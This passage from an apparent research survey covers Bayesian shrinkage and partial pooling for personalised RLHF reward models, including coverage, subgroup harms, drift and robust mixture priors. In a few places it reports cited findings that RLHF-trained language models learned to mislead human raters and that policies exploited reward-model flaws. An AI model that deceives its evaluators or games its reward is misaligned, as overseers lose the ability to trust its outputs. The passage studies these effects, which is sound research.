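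Calibration has improved more where the labels don't come from people. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores the individual steps of a solution and reduces calibration error from 0.187 to 0.126. Its labels come from running a model repeatedly from each step and counting successes. Such labels have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is judging, so the problem that pooling across people is meant to solve doesn't arise.

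### Coverage

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for rewards when raters differ in reliability. All raters share one reward function. A multiplier, which depends on characteristics such as age and education, makes some people's choices follow it more closely than others':

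P(A preferred to B) = logistic(multiplier × (r(A) − r(B))).

An algorithm improves the reward function and the multiplier in turn. In simulations with three reward features, the nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, and about 95% of the time with 600.

Those simulations drew their data from the model that the method assumes. The same check isn't possible on PRISM, where the true rewards are unknown. The theory also assumes that all 42,306 comparisons are independent, although each participant supplied about 28 of them. If people's tastes differ, comparisons from the same person are partly redundant. Even a correlation of 0.05 within each person would require intervals about 50% wider.

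Intervals that are too narrow might also help explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Liu, Lu and Sun found statistically significant differences in reliability by age, location and familiarity with language models. Raj checked six characteristics, including age and region, and found that only gender was predictive, explaining under 2% of the variance in offsets. The studies measure different things, one using choices and the other scores, so both could be right.

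A more fundamental limitation is that these intervals describe only the shared reward function, not how far one person's rewards may be from it. PEBS doesn't provide intervals, but its variances imply an empirical Bayes interval of about ±14 points for the offset of someone with six ratings. Coverage is worst for unusual raters, as expected from Hoff's results. It is 80% for a rater two between-rater standard deviations from the average and 48% for a rater three standard deviations away.

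Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if the prior is wrong. The developer sets aside some judgements, measures how surprising each one is under the model, and picks a cut-off that excludes the most surprising 5%. If a new judgement is exchangeable with those set aside, it is equally likely to fall anywhere when they are ranked together by surprise, so it falls within the cut-off about 95% of the time even if the model is poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies this method to numerical rewards to get an interval for each response.

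Comparisons need an extra step because the rewards are never observed. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first finds the set of choices that are plausible under the model for a pair, which may be A, B or both. It then keeps every reward gap that would make a choice from that set likely enough. A constant added to both rewards cancels here too, so the guarantee covers only differences in reward.

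For human preferences, this guarantee may be easy to meet without learning much. A model that is right on 65% of comparisons has to include both answers in most of its 95% sets of plausible choices, and when a set includes both, every reward gap qualifies. The guarantee also weakens if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With 95% sets and a 90% coverage target, an average error of five percentage points in the Bradley–Terry probabilities lowers the guaranteed coverage to 80%.

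Conformal coverage is an average over people and prompts, so coverage could be 99% for most users and 50% for a few. None of these studies measures coverage for each person under a reward model that uses partial pooling. Doing so would require many repeated judgements from each of many people, which developers lack.

### Shrinkage baselines in reinforcement learning

Two recent methods use nearly the same shrinkage formula as PEBS for a different purpose. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often sample several answers to each prompt and score them. They then subtract a baseline from each score, usually the average for that prompt, so that training favours answers that are better than the model's usual ones. This average is noisy when there are only a few answers per prompt.

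*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a task whose true value is the model's success rate on it, and shrinks each prompt's average reward towards the average over all prompts. With eight answers per prompt, the model trained this way averaged 65.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.3% for the model trained with the ordinary baseline. With 16 answers the figures were 64.6% and 63.2%, and with 32 the ordinary baseline was slightly ahead.

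Han and colleagues don't subtract the sampling noise when they estimate how much prompts differ, because doing so could produce a negative variance estimate. With their formula, the overall average can never get more than half the weight, even when the prompts hardly differ.

In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) leave each answer's own score out of its baseline, which keeps the training signal correct on average. Their method reduced the variance of the training updates by 11% to 67% in four experiments.

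Neither method calibrates a reward model. If a reward model overrates every answer by two points, the baseline is also two points too high, so subtracting it cancels the error but leaves the reward model's scores uncorrected. Zeng and colleagues ran one experiment with a reward model trained on preference comparisons, and the language model's win rate on a standard benchmark rose from 55.3% to 56.7%. But the reward model stayed fixed during training, so it gave any particular answer the same score before and after.

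## When does the assumption of exchangeable tasks fail?

The assumption fails when the developer already has a reason to expect particular tasks to differ from the rest. Unusual tasks don't violate it if nobody could have said beforehand which they would be. But a radiologist who judges answers about X-rays will probably penalise mistakes that other raters miss, and the developer knows this before the radiologist has judged any answers. An exchangeable prior can't encode this knowledge because, as *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026) explains, it can't describe which units are related.

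### What shrinkage costs a distant task

Suppose a task's true value lies at a distance δ from the shared mean. The expected squared error of its shrunken estimate is the earlier formula with δ² in place of τ²:

ω²V + (1 − ω)²δ².

Without pooling, the expected squared error is V. The two are equal when (1 − ω)δ² = (1 + ω)V. Substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + V) shows that shrinkage is worse than no pooling when

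δ² > V + 2τ².

With V = 4 and τ² = 1, the weight ω is 0.2 and the threshold is δ² = 6, a distance of about 2.45. These variances are roughly right for someone who has compared one pair of answers once. The formula assumes measured values, so it is only a guide for comparisons.

| Distance δ | Expected squared error after shrinkage | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
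| 1 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 65% |
| 2.45 | 4.00 | 30% |
| 3 | 5.92 | 5% |
| 5 | 16.16 | 0% |

The task's own estimate has an expected squared error of 4 in every row. Efron and Morris pointed out in 1971 that the usual Bayes estimator can have a large error when the true value is far from the prior mean. The stated variance is 0.8 in every row, so it does not indicate when a task is far from the mean.

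In a normal population, only 1.4% of tasks lie more than 2.45 between-task standard deviations from the mean. More data per task lowers the threshold, because the task's own estimate becomes harder to beat, but never below √2 standard deviations. So with the right variances, shrinkage raises the expected error for at most 16% of tasks, and when data are plentiful it raises it very little. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019), around 90% of the experimental variants gained accuracy from empirical Bayes, which is in line with this limit. (The 28% of raters who lost out under PEBS did so relative to complete pooling, which is a different comparison.)

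These percentages hold only if the new tasks come from the same population as the old ones. If a developer applies the prior to a group whose members all lie 3 units from the mean, every one of them can expect to be worse off. Fitting the prior to more people from the original population wouldn't help.

### Distinct groups

Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer formal answers to casual ones by 3 units of reward on average, and the other half prefer casual answers by 3, with a variance of 1 within each half. The average reward gap across all users is zero, but almost no individual user has a gap near zero. Lee and colleagues use a similar example to explain how a single reward model can fail both kinds of user.

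Partial pooling does better because the between-person variance across all users is now 10, so the estimates shrink less. When V is 4, the expected squared error is 2.9, compared with 4 for no pooling. But shrinking each person's estimate towards the average of their own half would reduce the error to 0.8, so ignoring the groups loses most of the possible improvement.

A small group can do worse than that. Suppose 90% of users have an average reward gap of 0 and 10% have an average of 5, again with a variance of 1 within each group. Pooling everyone cuts the average squared error from 4 to 1.8 across all users but raises it from 4 to 7.3 for the minority. *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023) discusses this problem as the "tyranny of the majority".

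If nobody knows which group each user belongs to, the users are still exchangeable, but their reward functions do not come from a single normal distribution. Exchangeability fails once the developer has information that predicts the group, such as a hearing test result.

*Predicting preference judgments of individual normal and hearing-impaired listeners with Gaussian processes* (Groot, Heskes and colleagues, 2011) provides a real example. The preferences of 14 listeners with normal hearing differed significantly from those of 18 with impaired hearing. Groot and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear perception in the impaired group, which showed up particularly when these listeners compared sentences with different amounts of peak clipping (a distortion that flattens the loudest parts of a sound). Fitting a model to each individual also significantly improved predictions for this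 group.

A significant difference between the two groups doesn't show how much pooling them would reduce accuracy. Birlutiu and colleagues learned a separate prior for each group, so the improvement they report comes from pooling people they already had reason to think were similar. Two groups may also be too few. *A Gaussian process mixture prior for hearing loss modeling* fits a mixture of GPs to hearing tests from about 85,000 people, and the mixture outperformed an optimised GP model on a test set.

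For reward models, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, compared accuracy for common and rare preferences on two benchmarks.

| | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley–Terry model | 88% | 57% | 79% | 31% |
| VPL | 87% | 50% | 77% | 31% |
| P-RLHF | 89% | 70% | 78% | 70% |

An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so reversing the model's predictions for the minority would have made them more accurate. The worst-served people in PRISM were chosen for their low scores, so luck might explain the low accuracy for them. Luck can't easily explain the 31%, because Zhao and colleagues define the groups by how common a preference is. VPL and P-RLHF both personalise their rewards, so a model that can represent different tastes won't necessarily learn the rare ones.

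### When the amount of feedback depends on the preferences

The usual shrinkage formula assumes that the precision of a task's estimate carries no information about the task's true value. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies a case where this assumption fails. The tasks are US Census tracts, and the value to estimate is the chance that a Black child from a low-income family there grows up to have a high income. Tracts with many such families supply more data, but this chance tends to be lower in them. The imprecise estimates therefore come mostly from tracts where the chance is higher, and shrinkage pulls these estimates hardest towards a mean that is too low for them.

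In simulations based on these data, standard shrinkage achieved an average of 70% of the possible reduction in squared error across 15 measures of mobility, and as little as 40% for some. For a few measures, it was worse than no pooling, in that the tracts with the highest shrunken estimates were less mobile than those with the highest raw estimates.

The same thing could happen with ratings of a chatbot. Suppose half the users are enthusiasts who each rate 16 answers, with a true average of 7 out of 10. The other half rate one answer each, with a true average of 4. The variance within each half is 1 and the noise variance is 4, as before. Because enthusiasts get more weight, generalised least squares puts the shared mean at about 6.0. The estimates for the occasional users are then 1.1 points too high on average, with an expected squared error of 2.4. Shrinking towards the occasional users'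 group average would reduce that error to 0.8. Recruiting more users in the same proportions would not reduce the bias.

Voluntary feedback is probably the most exposed to this problem. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers using a coding assistant clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) argues that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. If so, the users who respond vary more than the whole population, and someone fitting a reward model to their feedback would overestimate τ² and shrink too little.

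There is little direct evidence that people with unusual preferences supply fewer comparisons to reward-model data sets. Zhao and colleagues propose this as one cause of the low accuracy for minorities, but they don't isolate its effect. Differences between domains are easier to explain. Medical answers cost more to judge than small talk, so medicine will usually have fewer labels. A good medical answer also has to meet a different standard.

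### When preferences or standards drift

People may judge the same answers differently next year. If each person's judgements drift independently, the changes mostly cancel in the shared mean, although old judgements become a worse guide to each individual. A shift that everyone shares makes the old mean wrong for new judgements. For example, if raters become stricter by 1.5 points after the developer has estimated the prior, new estimates that put a weight of 0.2 on new data and 0.8 on the prior mean will be 1.2 points too high on average. Pooling more old judgements doesn't reduce this error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the outdated mean.

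In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and measured how their answers changed across sessions spread over up to two weeks. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison involved several trade-offs.

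Models fitted to the same person's choices in different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Personal Bradley–Terry models had an error 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with the least stable answers and models than for the most stable people. When Keswani and colleagues trained on one session and tested on later ones, the error for this unstable group rose significantly over time in three of four cases.

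These results don't establish that people's values changed, because tired or inattentive people also give inconsistent answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset, in which one person gave scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions to the same reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The paper attributes 57% of such inconsistencies to content that gave people no basis for a stable opinion, such as an exchange of greetings. A developer who mistook this noise for drift might discard old judgements that were still informative.

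Working conditions could produce a shift that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change which answers raters reward, and that raters working under the same conditions may change in the same direction. Averaging over raters would then not remove the bias. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim to have found such a shift in any deployed model's data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also lists whether repeated labelling changes people's preferences as an open question.

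### When the new task lies outside the sampled population

A prior learned from one set of people or domains may not apply to another. A reward model fitted to pooled data from everyday questions, for example, has no data on what makes a proof or a large program good. Experts might judge these by different criteria than ordinary raters, who might miss the errors.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two crowd workers with two screened experts on each item in MultiPref. In the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This doesn't prove that expertise caused the disagreement, because if four interchangeable people each had an independent 82% chance of choosing the same answer, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time, ignoring ties.

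Ratings of empathy give clearer evidence of a systematic difference between groups of raters. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers rated responses as more empathic than trained experts did. Random errors would not make one group's ratings consistently higher. A prior mean learned from the crowd workers' ratings would therefore be too high for predicting the experts' ratings.

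When the work is too hard for the raters to judge, collecting their judgements on the new task may not help. In the earlier kinds of failure, enough data from the new task outweighs a bad prior. But if raters consistently mistake a persuasive wrong answer for a right one, the new data have the same error as the prior. The sampling variance V shrinks as judgements accumulate, but the estimate converges to the wrong value.

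Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters between 3 and 10 minutes to check each answer. After training with human feedback, the language models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also warns that human annotators may lack the expertise to judge mathematics and code, and considers language models more reliable in those areas.

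### When the outputs change

Even if the people are exchangeable, the outputs they judged may not resemble those the reward model will have to score. The assumption that they do is separate, and concerns inputs rather than tasks.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a large box. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. It may then score a small red box higher than a large blue one. Pooling feedback from more people would not help if they all saw the same red and blue boxes, because the shared prior would learn the same shortcut.

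Changes that seem minor to a person can also matter. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy at ranking the same answers to mathematics problems fell from 74% to 58% when the questions were removed. Accuracy fell much less when they masked the question but kept the chat format, so the format change probably contributed to the drop.

Training or selection against a reward model makes such errors more harmful, because both favour the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose the true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with variance 1, and the errors average zero. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 3.5 above the mean. Half of that excess is error, so the chosen answer is overrated by about 1.8 on average. *Reinforcement Learning from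 Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on outputs where its error is large and positive.

In this example, the chosen answer is still much better than average. Whether more selection eventually makes things worse depends on the most extreme errors. Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, and assume that the true rewards have upper and lower limits:

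- With normal errors that are independent of the true reward, quality keeps rising towards its maximum as N grows.
- With Laplace errors, which produce large values more often, quality levels off.
- With heavier tails still, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.
- If the errors are normal but largest for bad answers, selection can end up worse than choosing at random.

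They then examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on programming problems, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered correctness by 17 percentage points compared with choosing one at random. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure based on the highest scores at predicting where limiting N would help, so a developer may not need a special test to spot the risk.

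These failures were rarer than the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) might lead one to expect. It cites theoretical work in which an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But selecting the best of 32 answers is mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning can also change the kind of answer that a language model writes. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model learned to exploit this until training collapsed.

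Pooling could spread such a flaw to everyone's reward model. If the shared mean of a GP overrates apologies and a new user has judged only answers without apologies, that user's personalised reward model will probably overrate them too. Optimisation pushes the language model towards outputs that few people have judged, where the prior matters most. This is an inference from the GP formula, and none of these studies tests it with a learned prior mean. The effect may also vary between users, since *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) reports that reward models learned from different users differ substantially in how easily a policy can be optimised against them.

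### Which failures could a developer see in the data?

A few judgements from one person usually aren't enough to show that shrinkage is making the estimate for that person worse. With V = 4 and τ² = 1, estimates from different people have a standard deviation of 2.24 around the shared mean. If someone's true value is at the threshold distance of 2.45, their estimate will on average be only 1.1 standard deviations from the mean, which is common. But if 20 people share a known attribute and the average of their true values is 2.45 from the shared mean, the average of their estimates has a standard error of about 0.5. That average would be nearly five standard errors from the shared mean, so the difference would be easy to detect.

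Groups are much harder to find without such a label. A mixture of two equally large normal groups with the same variance has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The means would have to differ by more than 4.5 units if each person gave one noisy judgement, but only by 2.2 units if each gave sixteen.

| Failure | What could reveal it | What would stay hidden |
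|---|---|---|
| Distinct groups | Different averages for groups with a recorded label | Unlabelled groups, unless they are far apart or have plenty of data |
| Feedback that depends on preferences | A trend when the developer plots each person's estimate against its standard error | The preferences of people who gave no feedback |
| Drift | More disagreement between sessions than within a session on repeated comparisons | Whether a real change came from reflection, fatigue or something else |
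| A task outside the population | Checks by suitable experts, or objective tests such as running a program | Errors that all available raters share |
| Over-optimisation | Independent checks of the highest-scoring outputs | Flaws that appear only under stronger optimisation |

Some data sets lack the information needed for these checks. In PRISM, as Jha notes, only one person rated each conversation, so the data can't show how two people differ on the same one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that preference data often include timestamps but rarely record workload, breaks or what else a rater had seen that day.

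A check for over-optimisation can miss flaws if it uses too few outputs per prompt. Gui and colleagues prove a limit on the effect of a flaw confined to the highest-scoring answers. If the flaw affects only the top 0.1%, it can change the correctness of best-of-32 selection by at most 3 percentage points, but it can change the correctness of best-of-1,000 selection by up to 63. A reward model can therefore pass a test with 32 answers per prompt and still fail badly when a developer selects from a thousand.

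## What can be done when tasks are not exchangeable?

A developer who doubts that a new task resembles the old ones could fit it using only its own data, but would then lose the benefit of pooling where it is greatest. Several methods keep part of that benefit. Some require the developer to know in advance how the tasks differ, while others try to infer this from the data.

### Making the mean depend on the task

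Suppose a hospital knows that patients with weak kidneys clear a drug slowly. Its patients are not exchangeable, but patients with the same kidney function may be. This weaker assumption, called conditional exchangeability, is enough for the hospital to learn a prior mean m(x, z), where x is the dose and z is the patient's kidney function. The hospital needs no new algorithm, because generalised least squares and a neural-network mean can both take z as an extra input.

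The benefit of using features depends on how much of the between-task variance τ² they explain. With τ² = 1 and V = 4, shrinking towards one shared mean gives an expected squared error of 0.80. The error falls to 0.44 if the features explain half of τ², but only to 0.79 if they explain 2%. Each feature also adds a coefficient to estimate. With ten coefficients and one judgement from each of 100 people, errors in the coefficients add about 0.36 to the expected squared error, which cancels the gain from features that explain half of τ². With 600 people, those errors add about 0.06.

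The features that are easiest to record about people seem to explain little about their feedback. Recorded characteristics hardly predicted how generous Raj's raters were. *P-GenRM* reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 model judged a sample of PRISM comparisons. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the person, 63.3% with details such as age, religion and location, and 64.2% with the person's own instructions for how an AI should behave. Adding the person's ratings of what matters in an answer, and a persona inferred from earlier choices, raised it to 66.2%. People's stated preferences may therefore be more useful than their demographic details. But the test prompted o3 to judge and did not fit a prior, and differences of a point could be chance.

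### Using several means

If nobody has recorded what separates the groups, an algorithm can look for them in the judgements. The prior becomes a mixture with a separate mean for each group, and the algorithm infers which group each user belongs to. This can take very little data if the groups' means are far apart. In the earlier example of formal and casual answers, the two halves of the users had averages of +3 and −3. With a noise variance of 4, one judgement from each user lets the algorithm assign 91% of them to the correct half. If the averages were +1 and −1, it would assign only 67% correctly.

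Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, tested a clustering method called PREC on simulated walking robots. Thirty scripted users each labelled 50 short clips as good or bad. The users gave different weights to three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy use. PREC works as follows:

1. A network learns features of the robot's movements from everyone's clips, without using the labels.
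2. The algorithm assigns each user to whichever of K reward functions makes that user's labels most probable.
3. It refits each function to its own members' labels, and includes everyone else's labels with a weight of 0.05.
4. It repeats the assignment and refitting for eight rounds.

The weight of 0.05 acts like shrinkage towards the whole population. The other 29 users supply 59% of the total weight for a group with one member, while the other 20 supply 9% for a group of ten.

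Kim and colleagues used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the groups matched the users' true preferences. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though the alternative used the three true qualities. The alternative estimated each user's tastes separately before forming groups, so the estimates it grouped were noisy. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

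Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user on one of the robots. With 10 to 50 labels, robots trained on PREC's rewards generally satisfied users better than robots trained on one pooled reward or on a separate reward for each user. With 500, separate rewards gave the highest average satisfaction, which is unsurprising because PREC gives everyone in a group the same reward function. When labels were scarce, the pooled reward did best or nearly best for the least satisfied 30% of users, so clustering does not necessarily help the people whom pooling is expected to harm.

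Results with real annotators are much weaker. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) splits 21 Reddit TLDR annotators into two groups. The groups' reward models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for a single model fitted to all 21. All three are close to chance and far below the 68% that Cai and colleagues report for a pooled model on their version of the data. The comparison also omits the pooled model's accuracy on each group, so one group may simply have been easier to predict.

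*P-GenRM* uses 50 learned prototypes, each representing users with similar tastes. The model writes a scoring rubric for each user and scores the answers with it. It can also write several rubrics for each user, and apply rubrics written for the most similar users with the same prototype.

| Rubrics used | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| 1 for the user | 65.3% |
| 16 for the user | 66.7% |
| 32 for the user | 67.7% |
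| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 for similar users | 64.6% |
| 8 for similar users only | 57.7% |

Other people's rubrics were a poor substitute for the user's own. Adding eight of them raised accuracy by about 0.4 points over using 32 of the user's own, which is within the margin of error. Adding 16 made accuracy worse than using a single rubric. The method gives the similar users' average score the same weight as the user's own, however much feedback the user has supplied. The shrinkage formula would reduce the weight on the similar users' average as the user supplied more feedback, which might make the method less sensitive to a poor choice of similar users.

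### Weighting past tasks by relevance

Sometimes a developer knows which past tasks come from the new task's population but has only a few of them. Zhang, Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Transfer Bayesian Meta-Learning via Weighted Free Energy Minimization*, adapt PACOH, the method that learns a GP prior under a hyper-prior, to this situation. They replace its average loss over past tasks with

α × (average loss on the old population's tasks) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the new population's tasks).

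In one experiment, each task was a sloping wave measured at five points, and the new population's waves were shifted sideways. With 15 tasks from each population, the weighted method predicted better than PACOH trained on the 15 new tasks alone, and nearly as well as PACOH trained on 30 new tasks. With 12 old tasks and 18 new ones, the best α was about 0.2, so each old task counted 0.375 times as much as a new one. Zhang and colleagues also tried image classification, with general photographs as the old population and bird species as the new one, and the old tasks closed only part of the gap.

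The best weight depends on how far apart the populations are. Suppose 500 ordinary users and ten experts each judge one answer, with τ² = 1 and V = 4 as before. The ordinary users' average has an error variance of 0.01 and the experts' average has one of 0.5. If the true means of the two populations differ by b, the best estimate of the experts' mean gives the ordinary users' average a weight of

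0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 + b²).

This applies the shrinkage formula to populations instead of tasks. When b is 0.5, the weight is 66% and the expected squared error is 0.17. When b is 1.5, the weight is 18% and the error is 0.41. Using the experts alone gives an error of 0.5.

The developer doesn't know b, and ten experts are too few to show whether it is 0.5 or zero, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.71. Choosing α by trial and error also requires tasks from the new population. Because a bad fit may just be noise, the developer can't judge a task's relevance by how badly the current model fits it, the measure Meta Reward Modeling uses to weight people.

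### Adding a vague alternative to the prior

Clinical trials often supplement a small control group with control patients from earlier trials. If the earlier patients differ from the current ones, the comparison with the new drug is biased. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) describes a common safeguard, the robust meta-analytic prior. With probability w, the new trial is exchangeable with the old ones and the prior learned from them applies; otherwise, a vague prior applies. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the weight on the vague prior as the analyst's scepticism about the learned one.

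The analyst fixes w in advance, but the data then update it by Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (density of the data under the learned prior) / (density under the vague prior).

For example, suppose N(0, 1) has a weight of 80%, N(0, 100) has a weight of 20%, and V is 1. An observation of 1 is more probable under N(0, 1), whose weight rises to 96%. The estimate is 0.52, almost the same as the 0.50 from N(0, 1) alone. An observation of 5 reduces the weight on N(0, 1) to 6%, so the estimate is 4.81, whereas N(0, 1) alone would give 2.5.

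The table gives the expected squared error for tasks at different distances from the mean. Without pooling it is always 1.

| Distance from the mean | N(0, 1) alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 1.80 |

For tasks that really do come from N(0, 1), the safeguard raises the average error only from 0.50 to 0.53. It works least well at distances of 3 or 4, where the data are often not clearly inconsistent with the learned prior. An observation of 3, for instance, is still shrunk to 1.86. But the mixture's posterior variance does at least reflect the greater uncertainty, rising from 0.53 after an observation of 1 to 1.70 after an observation of 4, whereas N(0, 1) alone gives 0.5 in both cases.

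Making the alternative vaguer can defeat its purpose. With a variance of a million instead of 100, the vague prior spreads its probability so thinly that even an observation of 5 is more probable under N(0, 1), and the estimate drops back to 2.89. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysts can still use a very large variance if they choose the weight to match. Lowering the weight on N(0, 1) from 80% to 4% brings the estimates back to 0.52 and 4.87. A stated weight of 80% therefore means little unless the variance is also given.

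The same update works for a GP, with the marginal likelihood as the density of the data. For comparisons, though, a prior that is vague about rewards makes strong predictions about choices. Suppose we give 80% of the weight to the earlier learned prior for the reward gap between answers A and B, which has mean 1 and variance 1, and 20% to a vague prior with mean 0 and variance 100. If a new person chooses B three times, the weight on the learned prior falls to 36%, as it should. But if the person chooses A three times, as the learned prior predicts, its weight also falls slightly, to 79%. This happens because the vague prior makes enormous gaps likely, so it predicts that most people will choose the same answer every time, whether that is A or B. A reward model would probably need an alternative with a much smaller variance.

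### Error rates in simulated trials

Exchangeability–nonexchangeability (EXNEX) models apply the same idea to several tasks at once, with a separate weight for each. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials of one drug in five groups of 13 patients, each group with a different cancer. The response rate was 15% in groups where the drug was ineffective and 45% where it was effective. They set every method's threshold so that a drug that worked in no group would appear to work in any given group 10% of the time.

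When the drug worked in only one group, the false-positive rate in the other four rose to 16.9% with an ordinary hierarchical model and 11.8% with EXNEX. When the drug worked in every group but one, EXNEX had a false-positive rate of 16.1% in that group. This is a considerable risk to the group that differs, and the gain is modest. When the drug worked everywhere, EXNEX detected the effect 92.2% of the time, compared with 88.0% for separate analyses.

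Daniells and colleagues also tried excluding a group from pooling if its response rate was too far from every other group's. With the strictest cut-off, the false-positive rate was at most 11.2%, but the detection rate was only 89.8%, which meant losing more than half of the benefit of pooling.

With so few patients, the data barely change the weights. In a real trial with 7 to 20 patients per group, the weights started at 0.50 and ended between 0.36 and 0.50. The colorectal cancer group kept a weight of 0.50, the highest of the five, even though none of its ten patients responded and the other groups had response rates of 13% to 40%.

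Choosing better weights cannot completely remove this problem. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) explains that any fixed prior that favours the drug, including a mixture, raises the false-positive rate. For a reward model, the equivalent of a false positive would be to conclude that a new user shares the majority's preference when the user doesn't.

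A task can also be typical in one respect and unusual in another. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* allows for this by letting a group be exchangeable on side effects, on effectiveness, on both or on neither. By analogy, a user could have typical views on accuracy and unusual ones on brevity. But the number of combinations doubles with each added quality, so ten qualities would give 1,024 combinations.

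### Checking the new task against the prior

Before relying on a learned prior, a developer can check whether it predicted the new task's data reasonably well. In the one-number model, the task's own estimate d should be roughly normal around μ with variance τ² + V. The check fails if

|d − μ| / √(τ² + V) > 1.96,

which happens for 5% of tasks that do belong to the population. For a GP, the equivalent is to compare rᵀC⁻¹r with a chi-squared distribution, where r is the gap between the n measurements and the prior mean and C is their prior covariance plus noise.

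The table shows how many judgements it takes for a task at distance δ to have an 80% chance of failing the check, with τ² = 1 and a noise variance of 4. It also shows how much weight partial pooling would give to the task's own data with that many judgements.

| Distance δ | Judgements needed | Weight on the task's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 22 | 85% |
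| 2 | about 2,000 | over 99% |

The check catches extreme tasks quickly, but for moderately unusual ones it becomes reliable only when the prior has almost no effect. At a distance of 2.45, where shrinkage starts to do harm after one judgement, a single judgement fails the check only 17% of the time.

Detection can be even harder with comparisons. Suppose the prior for the gap between two answers has mean zero and variance 1. Under this prior, the probability of ten identical choices in a row, in either direction, is 5.8%, and the probability of eleven is 4.8%. A 5% check therefore can't flag anyone who has compared that pair ten times or fewer. With eleven comparisons, it flags a person only if all their choices are identical, which happens just 59% of the time even when the true gap is 3.

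Detecting that a group differs from the population takes far less data per person when its members are known, as in the earlier example of 20 people with a shared attribute. Suppose the members of a new group differ from the population by 2.45 on average, with a variance of 1 among themselves. One judgement from each of seven members gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 25 judgements from one person. If the average difference were 2, ten members would be enough, compared with about 2,000 judgements from one person. A developer entering a new market or profession should therefore test the prior on a few judgements from many people before using it for anyone there.

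### Choosing which judgements to buy

The alternative to a better prior is better data from the new task. Experimental design chooses questions by how much their answers would reveal. For a Bradley–Terry model with features φ, a comparison of A and B provides Fisher information

p(1 − p)(φ(A) − φ(B))(φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ,

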